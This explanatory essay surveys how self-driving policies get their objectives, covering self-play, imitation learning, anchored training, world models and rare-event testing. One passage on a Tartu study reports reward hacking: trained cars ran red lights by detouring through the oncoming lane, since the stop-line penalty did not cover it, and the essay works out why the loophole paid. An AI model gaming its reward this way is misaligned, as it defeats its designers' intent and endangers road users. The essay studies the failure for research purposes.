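In August 2026 Sisask et al., three researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia, published an attempt to follow the Gigaflow recipe on a map of their own city, where they hope to run a real car. They trained two networks on 436 km of Tartu's lanes. One is similar in design to Gigaflow's, and the other is a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each has about 600,000 parameters, a tenth as many as Gigaflow's. The first trained on 630 years of driving and the Transformer on 57.

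They tested both in CARLA. The table gives the driving score, with the share of the route completed in brackets.

| CARLA routes | First network | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | 30 (56%) | 29 (84%) | 93 (97%) |
| LAV | 27 (52%) | 17 (80%) | 99 (99%) |
| Longest6 | 18 (36%) | 23 (67%) | 92 (99%) |

The Transformer got much further along its routes than the first network and had fewer collisions with vehicles, but it scored higher on only one of the three sets, partly because it had more red-light violations on all three. Sisask et al. watched recordings of 110 of these violations and 117 stop-sign violations.

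| Offence | Share | What happened | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 84% | The light turned red after the car had crossed the stop line | Agreeing on the definition |
| Red light | 16% | The car went around the stop line through the oncoming lane | The reward |
| Stop sign | 62% | The car did not stop, but had no one to yield to | The reward |
| Stop sign | 24% | The car yielded, but before or after the sign | The reward |
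| Stop sign | 14% | The car did not stop and created a danger | The reward or the skill |

The 84 percent is an estimate, and it results from a difference in how the Tartu simulator and CARLA define running a red light. The Tartu simulator penalises a car if any part of it is over the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light changes. The cars had learned the Tartu rule but were tested on CARLA's. Better perception or planning would not have helped, because the cars were already doing what their designers had specified. On a real road, the right definition would depend on the law.

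The 16 percent are cases of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the stated reward in a way its designers did not intend. The stop line in the simulator spans only the lane that enters the intersection. A car that moves into the oncoming lane can run a red light without touching the line, so it receives no penalty.

The detour lost the car fewer points than crossing the line on red, which carried a penalty of 1 point in the tests. By the published formula, the penalty for driving against the traffic was at most 0.025 points per tenth of a second, so two seconds in the oncoming lane lost at most 0.5. The detour took skill, because the car had to perceive the light, plan a way around the line and avoid oncoming traffic. A better driver with the same reward might do it more often. Sisask et al. propose an extra penalty for driving through an intersection while the light is red, which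 would correct the objective without reducing the car's driving skill.

Gigaflow's cars hardly ever ran red lights in CARLA. Sisask et al. believe that its lights and penalties worked in nearly the same way, but they do not explain why the cars behaved differently. I calculate from Gigaflow's formula that, with the cautious weights, a car would have lost about 0.3 points by taking a two-second detour at 5 m/s and 1 point by crossing the line, so the detour should have been the better choice there too. We can therefore find a loophole by reading a reward function, but we can't tell from the function whether a trained network will use it.

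Most of the stop-sign violations also follow from the specification. The Tartu map does not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and yield signs are far more common in the city. The researchers therefore treated every sign as a yield sign and did not penalize driving past one. A car that rolls through an empty intersection is behaving as they intended for Tartu, but CARLA counts this as a violation when there is a stop sign.

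The dangerous 14 percent are harder to classify. Sisask et al. conclude that their cars rely too much on other vehicles to cooperate. In training, the other vehicles were mostly copies that had learned to avoid collisions, so a car that pushed ahead could often expect the others to brake. CARLA's traffic behaves differently, which made the car's predictions wrong. This is distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use. Either better predictions or a penalty for not stopping would have prevented many of these incidents.

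Other failures came from a lack of skill. The cars left their route in 45 percent of scenarios, often because stopped vehicles blocked the way to the next waypoint. In 17 percent they got stuck, for example halfway through a kind of tight turn that Tartu did not have. Changing the reward for red lights or stop signs would not have prevented these failures. The Transformer was better at avoiding collisions. It had 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision over all three sets of routes, which is broadly similar to Gigaflow's record.

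The study cannot show why Gigaflow did so much better overall, because the Tartu researchers used smaller networks, less driving experience, a different map and slightly different rewards all at once. They expect more training and larger models to help, although model size made little difference in their early experiments.

### What the cars learned without a reward for it

Sisask et al. then built scenarios on the Tartu map to find out which traffic rules the Transformer had learned. In 128 of them, the car started in the wrong lane for its next turn. It changed lanes in time in all but one, though for left turns it did so only one to three seconds before turning.

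In another 63 scenarios, two cars approached an intersection or roundabout, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line on a side road, and would have collided if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road, which had priority, gave way in 59 percent of cases. The researchers then ran the scenarios again, hiding the stop line positions that the network normally received as input. The outcome changed in only one of the 63, so there was no sign in this test that the network used the lines to decide who should go first.

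The cars had solved the problem their reward defined. Any convention that keeps two cars from colliding earns the same reward, whether it gives priority to the main road or to the bolder driver. Copies of one network can settle on any of these conventions, and the one they settled on works as long as all the traffic shares it. A human driver on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait. The Tartu cars could clearly judge speeds and gaps well enough to wait, but their reward did not favor the human convention over their own.

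When a pedestrian was walking across a crosswalk, the car yielded in 85 percent of 64 scenarios, although the reward had no term for yielding to pedestrians. It usually yielded by driving over the crosswalk behind the pedestrian (71 percent of all scenarios) rather than by stopping first (14 percent). In the remaining 15 percent, it drove across in front of the pedestrian. When the pedestrian was still waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39 percent of cases.

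This pattern suggests that the car has learned to avoid collisions rather than to give way. The network receives no label distinguishing pedestrians from vehicles, though their size and speed give some indication. The car has to avoid a pedestrian who is already in the road, but it can ignore one at the kerb without penalty, because waiting does not bother a simulated pedestrian.

The random weights changed behaviour, mostly when they were low. Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 were involved in 49 percent of collisions, although only about 19 percent of random pairs would include such a car. Cars with any off-road weight above 0.25 avoided the edge of the road equally well. Sisask et al. suggest that hitting the edge rarely gains a car anything, so a modest penalty is enough. The exact size of a penalty matters most when breaking the rule benefits the car, as running a red light does.

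### From exact positions to cameras

The simulators gave these cars most of the information that a real car has to get through perception. In Tartu, the network received the exact position, size and speed of nearby objects, including objects that a wall would hide from a real car. Gigaflow added some noise and limited how many road users the network could observe, but it also left out most of perception. Self-play on exact positions teaches a car how to respond to a pedestrian it has detected, but it doesn't teach detection, and Uber's software in Tempe failed at the perception stage.

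Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) have begun to close this gap. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, they first trained a teacher on exact positions, using random reward weights as Gigaflow did. A student network then drove in a simulator that draws road users as plain boxes seen from the car, and learned to reproduce the paths the teacher would have taken. Finally, they retrained only the student's perception to work with real camera images. On HUGSIM, a photorealistic benchmark, the student averaged 38.5, against 38.1 for the best rival trained on human driving. On the hardest scenarios, the student scored 21.6, while another version of that rival scored 32.5.

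*TerraTransfer* (2026) also trains a camera-based student from a self-play teacher. The student only copies the teacher and never receives the reward. If the teacher has learned to go around red lights through the oncoming lane, the student can learn to do the same, and an engineer who inspects the student's training will find no reward function to correct.

All these results come from simulation or recorded data. According to *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), few researchers have put simulator-trained driving policies on real roads, and a policy that does well in simulation can fail when transferred directly. The policies' performance also may not depend on practising against copies of themselves. *DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training a single car among other traffic and finds no consistent advantage for self-play, even with twice as many training updates.

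### Writing more of the rules back in

The best self-play results of 2026 come from longer rewards. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 23 adjustable reward parameters, built at the simulation software company Applied Intuition. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses at least 3 for running a red light and 5 for a stop-sign violation. To obey a stop sign, it has to stay below a set speed for a set time. Unlike Gigaflow, TerraZero does not randomise the weights for these two offences, so no car in training treats red lights as optional. It also counts a goal as reached only if the car is going slower than 3 m/s, so cars cannot collect the points by racing through.

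Wu and colleagues' planner scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. Because nuPlan's score does not account for red lights, this small lead cannot show whether the new penalties worked. The planner also scored 70.87 on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds construction zones, accident sites and jaywalkers to recorded scenes. The best earlier planner, which uses hand-written rules, had scored 63.66.

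The car in these tests had practised among scripted pedestrians. Several of the same researchers later trained a car alongside pedestrians and cyclists that were also learning, with their own rewards (*SHRED*; Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They also doubled a vehicle's collision penalty for hitting a pedestrian. Their car scored 67.50 on InterPlan, compared with 54.19 when they trained it with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. More varied traffic thus made the car more skilled, but the researchers warn that conventions such as right of way may not emerge if the objectives leave them out.

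A stop sign is fairly easy to put into a reward because a program can measure speed and time, but right of way is harder. Sisask et al. write that they have "yet to come up with a general algorithm" for judging whether a car yielded at a stop line. A car that pulls out of a side road four seconds ahead of another may have yielded properly or may have forced the other to slow down. A program could replay the scene without the first car and check whether the second would have gone faster. But drivers slow down a little for many reasons, and someone would still have to decide how much slowing counts. People judge this at every intersection without a formula, which is why Sisask et al. suggest combining self-play with recordings of human driving.

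## Taking the objective from human driving

Companies have recorded a great deal of human driving. A car trained to copy these recordings might learn the rules of right of way, and much else that people want from a driver, without anyone having to specify any of it in a reward.

The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, turns driving into a prediction problem. Every recorded moment pairs an observation o, such as the positions of nearby cars, with the action a that the human took. Training adjusts the network to lower

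loss = average of −log π(a | o)

where π(a | o) is the probability that the network gave to the human's action. A moment adds 0.1 to the sum if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1.

The formula has no term for crashes, lanes or the law, but it is still an objective, with weights that nobody chose deliberately. An error in predicting a steering correction on an empty road counts as much as an equally large error in predicting braking for a child. Hard braking is rare in recordings, so a network can get most of it wrong and still have a low loss.

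### Sixty days of driving

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale's *ChauffeurNet* (Waymo, 2018) trained a network on about 60 days' worth of continuous human driving. A separate perception system gave the network a clean top-down drawing of the road, the traffic lights and everyone nearby, and the network predicted the car's path for the next two seconds. Even with this help, imitating human drivers was not enough. On a narrow street, the network sometimes got stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

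The main difficulty is that small errors compound. Suppose a cloned car adds 1 cm of sideways error every tenth of a second, and its steering multiplies whatever error it already has by a factor k. After n steps the error in centimetres is

1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1)

If the car has learned to steer back towards the middle of the lane, k is below 1. At k = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 cm. If the car responds slightly wrongly, so that k = 1.1, the error reaches 1.6 m after three seconds and 11.6 m after five. Recordings of good drivers contain little evidence about how to steer back, because good drivers rarely stray far enough to need to.

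*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows mathematically that an imitating policy's error can grow exponentially with time even when the system it controls is stable, because the feedback between the system and an imperfect copy of the expert creates instability. It also shows that demonstrations covering a wide enough range of situations avoid the problem.

Bansal and colleagues artificially widened the range of situations in the training data by shifting the car up to half a metre from its recorded position, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth path back to where the human had gone. They also added penalties to the loss for overlapping another object, leaving the road and departing from the route. The recordings contained no crashes, so the collision penalty would have had little effect without the altered paths, some of which included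 collisions. They also switched off the imitation part of the loss for a random half of the training examples.

The altered paths add experience and the penalties change the objective, so testing them one at a time comes close to a repair test. In 20 simulated runs that started with the car off-centre before a curve, the cloned network never recovered. With the altered paths, it recovered in the 10 runs with lower starting speeds, and adding the penalties did not clearly improve on this. It recovered in all 20 only once the researchers also reduced the influence of imitation. When the car had to pass a parked vehicle, the version trained without imitation in half of its examples hit the vehicle in 10 percent of runs, while every other version hit it about half the time.

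Waymo drove a real car with this last version. The version drove much better than the plain clone, although it predicted recorded human paths less accurately. Low prediction error was therefore a poor guide for choosing which network to put in a car.

### Copying the brake light

Bansal and colleagues also trained the plain clone not to rely too heavily on the car's own recent path, which was one of the network's inputs. A driver who is already slowing for a stop sign usually keeps slowing, so a network can predict the recording well by continuing whatever the car was doing. But when the network drives, the recent path is its own, and it may never start slowing for the sign. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues. They then tested it in 20 simulated scenes, each with and without the stop sign, and it behaved correctly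 in all of them.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named the fault in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* and gave a simple example. A network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Suppose the driver brakes for five seconds, or 50 recorded steps, and the light comes on one step late. The rule "brake when the light is on" matches the driver on 49 of those 50 steps. On the road, a car following this rule never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

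The usual symptom is that the policy performs worse when given more information. De Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the inputs in several simulated control tasks and video games. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted the expert's moves more accurately but played worse. They also cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game, where a network that received the car's past positions predicted human driving better than one that did not. It drove only about half as far, however, and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the results varied widely.

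Causal confusion is a capability failure by the repair test, because covering the dashboard fixes it without any change to the objective. The car that waits for the brake light has learned the wrong causal relation, and is not competently pursuing some other goal. The failure still resembles goal misgeneralisation in that the policy behaves correctly on the recordings and wrongly in use.

When two cues always occur together, recordings alone generally cannot show which one causes the driver's actions. De Haan and colleagues trained one network that could drive with any combination of its inputs hidden, then had to find which inputs to hide. They could ask a human expert what to do in selected situations, or let the network drive with different inputs hidden and compare its total rewards. The second method requires a reward function, which is a problem for anyone using imitation to avoid stating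 an objective.

### Adding a small reward

Four years after ChauffeurNet, Waymo researchers added a reward openly. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco to maximise

(expected total reward) + λ × (average of log π(a | s) over the recordings)

Here s is the situation, and the second term is behavioural cloning again, with its sign reversed because the policy is now maximising. λ sets the weight on imitation. The reward has only two terms, penalties for coming within a metre of another vehicle or of the road's edge.

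This reward is never positive, so by itself it gives the policy no incentive to drive anywhere. The policy has to learn from the recordings to make progress, obey traffic lights, keep to lanes and do everything else the reward leaves out. The table shows results for policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure means colliding or leaving the road within a 10-second scene, and the last column compares the distance covered with the human driver's.

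| Training | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Reward and cloning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the policy that combined reward and cloning had 38 percent fewer failures than the better of the two imitation methods. Over all scenes, it failed slightly more often than that method and covered less ground. Lu and colleagues sorted a small sample of failures by type. Of the combined policy's 40 failures, 7 came from moving into a lane wrongly, possibly because the reward has no term for lanes. None of the 40 failures for imitation with practice were of this type. In another 15 of the combined policy's failures, a recorded vehicle ran into the car because the recorded vehicles could not react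 when the car departed from what the human had done.

### What persists in current systems

Both old problems remain. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz, 2026) trained the same network in two ways and tested each version on nuPlan with traffic that reacts. The network scored 32.4 when it was trained to copy recorded human driving, and 86.5 when it practised in simulation with a reward for staying close to the human's recorded position and speed.

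Both versions were trying to follow the human, so most of the difference must come from skill gained by practice in recovering from their own mistakes. The gap exaggerates what engineers gain today, since the best cloned planners use larger networks and altered training data and score up to 83.3. A small part of the objective also came from outside the recordings. The simulation ends with a fixed penalty when the car hits something, leaves the road or strays too far. Canevaro and colleagues describe these conditions as limits on where the recording is a valid guide rather than as preferences about driving, but the penalty still discourages crashes.

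They also found signs of causal confusion. One leading cloned planner lost nearly 10 points when it received extra information about the car's own motion, but the same kind of information helped the network that had practised. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), driving networks can get competitive scores using only the car's own motion and its route, without seeing the road. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes an "inertia problem", in which a network learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and notes that researchers have needed a different fix for each variety of causal confusion. Some researchers blame distribution shift rather than causal confusion.

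Prediction error is still a misleading measure of driving quality. *Lao Siji* (2026), a project to adapt the open-source driving software openpilot, tried longer imitation training. The resulting version had the lowest prediction error of those compared but added the most failures that were the car's fault.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether networks respond to the right causes. They took real camera images with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian, and compared the paths that six published driving networks planned with and without the person. In 787 cases, the path planned without the pedestrian came within a metre of where the person would have been. The pedestrian's presence moved the path by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre of clearance in only 15 of these cases (1.9 percent). In a related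 test, darkening the images to look like night changed the planned paths two to four times as much as removing the pedestrian.

These results are alarming, but the networks only planned 2.5 seconds ahead from recorded images and never drove. In most of the scenes the recorded car was standing still, but Yang and colleagues entered its speed as 4 or 8 m/s, and some of the networks may have performed poorly because this speed conflicted with their other inputs. At least two of the six networks had also been trained by reinforcement learning, so imitation may not be the only cause.

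A network that drives towards a pedestrian may have failed to detect the person, or it may have detected the person and not treated that as a reason to brake. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies a similar question about other vehicles by looking inside the networks. Before near-collisions, both cloned policies and policies trained by reinforcement learning often contained no timely prediction of where the other vehicle would go. Correcting the mistaken prediction inside the network made the planned path safer, so in those cases repairing the world model helped without any change to the objective.

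### Half an hour of human driving

The systems above learned mostly from recorded driving. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues trained a system that learned mostly from self-play and less from recorded driving. They began with self-play on their short reward, which gives +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. This training covered 20 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of simulated driving, and took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

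Human driving came in through a second network, called the anchor. The researchers cloned it from a small number of recordings and then froze it. The self-play policy learned by minimising

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ × E[ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ π_θ(· | o) ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The adjustable numbers in the policy network |
| L_PPO | The ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the policy towards actions that earn more reward than expected |
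| τ(· \| o) | The probabilities that the anchor gives to each action after observation o |
| π_θ(· \| o) | The probabilities that the policy gives to the same actions |
| E | The average over the situations that the policy itself gets into |
| λ | The weight on departing from the anchor, set to 0.075 |

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the anchor's:

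D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σ τ(a | o) × log( τ(a | o) / π(a | o) )

Suppose the cars are approaching a narrow gap, and the anchor waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. A policy with the same probabilities has a divergence of 0. The divergence is 0.37 if the policy waits half the time and 1.76 if it waits one time in ten. Multiplying by λ gives penalties of 0.03 and 0.13. The penalty is large when a policy rarely does what people usually do, but small when it occasionally does something people never do. The policy can therefore still learn an unusual manoeuvre if doing so earns more reward.

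The average matters because errors compound, and cloning gives a network no guidance once it has drifted away from the recordings. Here the penalty and the reward apply wherever the policy ends up, although the anchor's guidance is less reliable in situations that no human demonstrated.

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes. In each scene, the policy controlled one car and everyone else followed a recording. The imitation model in the table is a version of SMART, a leading traffic model, that a different research group had fine-tuned in simulation.

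| Training | Human demonstrations | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

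Adding half an hour of human driving data reduced the agent's at-fault collision rate to less than half that of a model that had learned from 52 days of such data. The remaining collisions were also milder. Of these, 2 percent changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely, compared with 23 percent when the agent had no human data.

But cars left the road more often, in 1.4 percent of scenes instead of 0.6 percent. The anchor may be responsible, since it drove poorly. When it controlled a single car among recorded traffic, the 30-minute anchor reached its goal without an incident in only 37 percent of scenes.

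The improvement also depends on how one counts collisions. The test counts a collision as the car's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. A car that pulls out and gets hit from behind is not at fault, even if it should have yielded. With half an hour of human data, the rate of all collisions fell only from 2.7 to 2.0 percent, and the margins of error overlap. The combined rate of collisions and off-road events was 3.3 percent without human data, 3.4 percent with half an hour of it, and 2.8 percent with three hours. The experiment's reward takes away one point for either event, so by that measure half an hour of human driving made the cars no safer.

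The anchor clearly changed how the cars drove. Cars with it left larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at intersections. They also took an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, against 38 without it. As in Gigaflow, discounting gave the cars a reason to hurry. The rate here was 1 percent per step of a tenth of a second, so a car that arrived 26 steps later lost 23 percent of the value of reaching its goal. This rate was a technical setting, and no one had chosen it to reflect how much of a hurry passengers were in. The human data partly corrected the preference for speed that it created.

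The imitation model scored highest on a standard measure of resemblance to human traffic, but it also had the most collisions of the three approaches. Its resemblance score was 0.755, compared with about 0.725 for the anchored policies and 0.680 for plain self-play.

### More maps or more demonstrations

In another experiment, Cornelisse and colleagues varied how many scenes (which they call maps) the agents practised in. They then tested the agents on the 200 scenes with the most crossing traffic. The score is the share of runs in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

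| Maps for self-play | Score without demonstrations | Score with 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.312 | 0.425 |
| 100 | 0.598 | 0.722 |
| 1,000 | 0.868 | 0.897 |
| 10,000 | 0.891 | 0.926 |
| 50,000 | 0.908 | 0.931 |

This is close to a repair test on a whole training method. A car that practised on 10 maps without human data fails in 69 percent of runs. Adding half an hour of human driving demonstrations reduces that to 57 percent, while increasing the number of maps to 50,000 reduces it to 9 percent. Most of the improvement from adding maps had come by 1,000 maps.

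Even the smaller gain probably includes some skill on unfamiliar roads as well as better conduct. The 30 minutes of demonstrations came from 200 different scenes, so an agent that practised on only 10 maps was following an anchor that had learned from many more.

At-fault collisions, however, fell by 22 to 47 percent at every number of maps when the policy was trained to stay close to human driving data. Even with 50,000 maps, the human data cut the rate from 4.9 to 2.6 percent.

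### Whether good conduct is cheap

The contrast between 63 years of practice and half an hour of human driving might suggest that competence takes far more data to learn than good conduct. If that held in general, specifying what a car should aim at would be much easier than making it capable.

The two amounts are hard to compare. The 63 simulated years took only 15 hours of computing, and the 30 minutes leave out most of the human driving in the experiment. Each map was a nine-second recording of real traffic, and 50,000 of them add up to 125 hours. The agents started where the recorded road users had started, and their goals were the places those road users had reached at the end, though they did not copy the recorded movements. A goal 80 metres away in the left-turn lane indicates which way to turn, which lane to finish in and roughly how far a person would get in nine seconds. The recordings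 had therefore supplied much of the agents' conduct before training began.

Testing against recorded traffic also makes conduct look easier to learn. Recorded drivers cannot respond to the car by braking, hesitating or waving it through, so the test shows only whether the car fits into what people did when someone else was driving. Agents that practised directly against recordings had at-fault collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of such tests, a lower rate than any anchored policy, but they did worse than the anchored policies when driving among copies of themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their policies in the 200 crowded scenes against simple rule-based traffic that does react. The at-fault collision rate there was 3.8 percent for self-play without human data, 2.8 percent with 30 minutes of data, and 3.6 percent with three hours, which is barely better than with none.

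The experiment also covers only a narrow part of good driving. The network receives no information about traffic lights or signs, and the score does not depend on obeying them. The results do not show how much human driving it would take to teach a car when to stop for a pedestrian at the kerb or what to do at a school bus.

More human data can replace more of the stated objective. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, tied self-play to a large imitation model trained on the full set of 500,000 Waymo scenes. They found they could then remove the reward for reaching the goal without losing performance, because the imitation model already favoured going where people go. Their standard reward still penalised collisions and leaving the road.

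Someone also has to decide whom to copy. Cornelisse and colleagues took demonstrations only from expert drivers driving Waymo's own cars, partly because they had no guarantee of how well the surrounding drivers drove. This sensible choice was still a judgement about what good driving is. Copying everyone on the road would also have taught the car the average driver's speeding and rolling stops. Cornelisse and colleagues also had to choose λ, which sets how much reward a car should give up to behave more like the experts.

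The experiment supports the more limited claim that once agents have a goal, a penalty for crashing and many realistic places to practise, a small sample of careful driving can move them away from habits that work only among themselves. Even so, the at-fault collision rate was higher in the 200 crowded scenes, at between 2 and 3 percent, than in ordinary ones, at 0.7 percent. Cornelisse and colleagues think a likely reason is that nine-second recordings contain few difficult encounters, so the agents seldom practised them.

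## Building a model of the road and its rare events

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few difficult encounters, so a car trained on them gets little practice at handling such encounters. Companies now try to fill this gap with learned world models, which predict how a scene will develop and can generate scenes that nobody has recorded. Building these models takes far more data and computing than writing a reward function, which might suggest that making a car capable is harder than specifying what it should aim at.

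### What a car has to predict

Suppose a car approaches a crosswalk where a parked van hides part of the kerb, and a cyclist is riding towards the van. Someone may be standing behind the van. The cyclist may swing out to pass it or stop, and is more likely to stop if the car speeds up. A useful world model therefore has to represent objects the sensors cannot detect, what other people intend, and how they will react to the car.

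The model also has to represent uncertainty. Suppose a cyclist is equally likely to stay 0.5 m from the kerb or to swing out to 2.5 m. A network that minimises its average squared error will predict 1.5 m, and a car that relies on that prediction will pass too close half the time. The model should predict both outcomes and give a probability for each.

Feng, Wang and Yang (2025), in *A Survey of World Models for Autonomous Driving*, describe how learned models make such predictions. In simplified form, there are two steps:

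z_t = encoder(sensor data up to time t)

z_(t+1) ~ P(z_(t+1) | z_t, a_t)

The encoder compresses camera images, lidar and other sensor readings into a compact state z, a list of numbers that may not correspond to anything a person would name. A second network takes this state and an action a, such as gentle braking, and gives probabilities for the state a moment later. By feeding each predicted state back into the network, the car can simulate possible futures several seconds long and compare one in which it brakes with one in which it continues. A decoder can turn the predicted states back into images or lidar points.

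Training needs no human labels, because the next moment of each recording supplies the correct answer. But training also determines what the compact state keeps. A distant traffic cone may cover a few dozen of the million pixels in an image, so a model that drops it still predicts the image almost perfectly, although the cone may matter more to a driver than anything else in view.

### Models in the car and models for training

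A car can run a world model while it drives, to choose between actions. Engineers can also run one as a simulator, to train and test a policy. Waymo does both with versions of one large network, which it calls its foundation model and which underlies the Driver in the car, the Simulator, and a Critic that evaluates the driving. *Waymo AI* (bengravell) matches these three to the policy, the environment and the reward in reinforcement learning. The division is less distinct inside the Driver, where *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows a single decoder that outputs both the car's own actions and predictions of what other road users will do.

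In the car, new sensor data can correct a model's bad prediction within a fraction of a second. A simulator has no such correction, so a policy trained in it learns the simulator's errors as if they were facts about the world. These errors can also cause goal misgeneralisation. For example, if every closed lane in the simulator contains machinery, the policy may learn to avoid machinery instead of closed lanes.

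### How many miles without a crash

Evidence about the most dangerous events accumulates very slowly. If a car has λ fatal crashes per mile on average, the probability that it has none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 0.05 gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n miles without a crash, the 95 percent upper bound on the crash rate is 3/n per mile, because any higher rate would have produced at least one crash with more than 95 percent probability. American drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.

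| Standard to demonstrate | Highest acceptable rate | Miles needed without an event |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes as rare as American drivers' | 1 per 500,000 miles | 1.5 million |
| Fatal crashes as rare as American drivers' | 1.2 per 100 million miles | 250 million |
| Fatal crashes ten times as rare | 0.12 per 100 million miles | 2.5 billion |

Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles with no one at the wheel by the end of 2025, according to Tsui. If a fleet drove that far without a fatal crash, its record would rule out only fatal crash rates above about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is higher than the human average.

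Even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers could easily fail the 250-million-mile test. It would have 1.5 fatal crashes over that distance on average, and only a 22 percent chance of having none. A single crash would raise the required distance to about 395 million miles.

Some rare events are also missing from recordings of human drivers because they happen only to driverless cars. A forum post, *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, lists people who stand in a car's path to delay it, throw paint at its sensors or pretend to be road workers.

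### The curse of rarity

The rarity of dangerous events slows learning as well as testing. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) attribute the difficulty to the combination of rare dangers and a huge number of variables, including weather, road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. They argue that the industry's usual phrase, the "long tail" of unusual events, is vague.

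Training works by estimating, from a batch of examples, how to adjust each number in the network. Suppose only a fraction p of the examples carry information about a danger, and the adjustments from all the others cancel out on average. The others still add random noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that

variance using all examples ≥ (1/p) × variance using only the dangerous ones

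If only one example in a million matters, an estimate from all the data has at least a million times the variance of an estimate from only the examples that matter, and it would take a million times as many examples to remove the difference. The problem gets worse as the car gets safer, because it gets into fewer dangerous situations that it could learn from.

The factor of a million depends on ordinary and dangerous examples producing adjustments of similar size, which Liu and Feng argue is roughly true when training begins. The factor is probably much smaller for a network that already drives well, because such a network makes small errors in ordinary traffic and large ones in strange situations. Liu and Feng's figures on perception depend less on this theory. Ordinary examples can outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing data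 usually handle less than a thousand to one.

Liu and Feng suggest training on more rare events, building models that generalise and reason better, and preventing dangerous situations from arising, for example with roadside sensors. They are somewhat hopeful because people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours. Waymo is now generating many rare events, and Nvidia has built a model that reasons about them.

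### What Waymo showed

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that learned to generate interactive 3D scenes from a large and varied set of videos. Further training taught the model to produce both the camera images and the lidar data that a Waymo car would record. Waymo argues that simulators trained only on a company's own driving are limited by that experience, whereas Genie 3 learned from videos of things that no Waymo car has encountered.

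Engineers can change how the simulated car drives, for example to test whether it could safely have kept going where it actually yielded. They can also rearrange the road, traffic lights and other road users, or change the weather or create a whole new scene by describing it in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the images and lidar data that a Waymo car would have recorded on the same drive. A more efficient version of the model generates longer scenes, such as two drivers negotiating a narrow lane.

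| Claim | Evidence in the announcement | A stronger test |
|---|---|---|
| The model generates rare scenes for camera and lidar | Videos of a tornado and a flooded street, and a lidar view of an elephant | Compare generated lidar with real lidar of similar objects |
| Scenes stay realistic when the car takes a new route | Example videos | Drive both routes on a real road and compare |
| Converted dashcam videos match what a Waymo car would record | Examples from Norway, Utah and Death Valley | Send a Waymo car down the same road |
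| Practice in these scenes prepares the car for rare events | None | Compare cars trained with and without them |

The videos are good evidence that the model can produce varied, convincing scenes on request, but they don't show whether the scenes are accurate enough to train or test a car. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluations with the announcement. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that Waymo cites internal benchmarks. Raquel Urtasun, chief executive of the rival company Waabi, thinks companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic. Waabi gives its own simulator a "realism score" of 99.7 percent, based on how closely a vehicle's driving in simulation matches its driving in reality. But this comparison can't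 be used for tornadoes, because it works only for situations that someone can stage on a real road.

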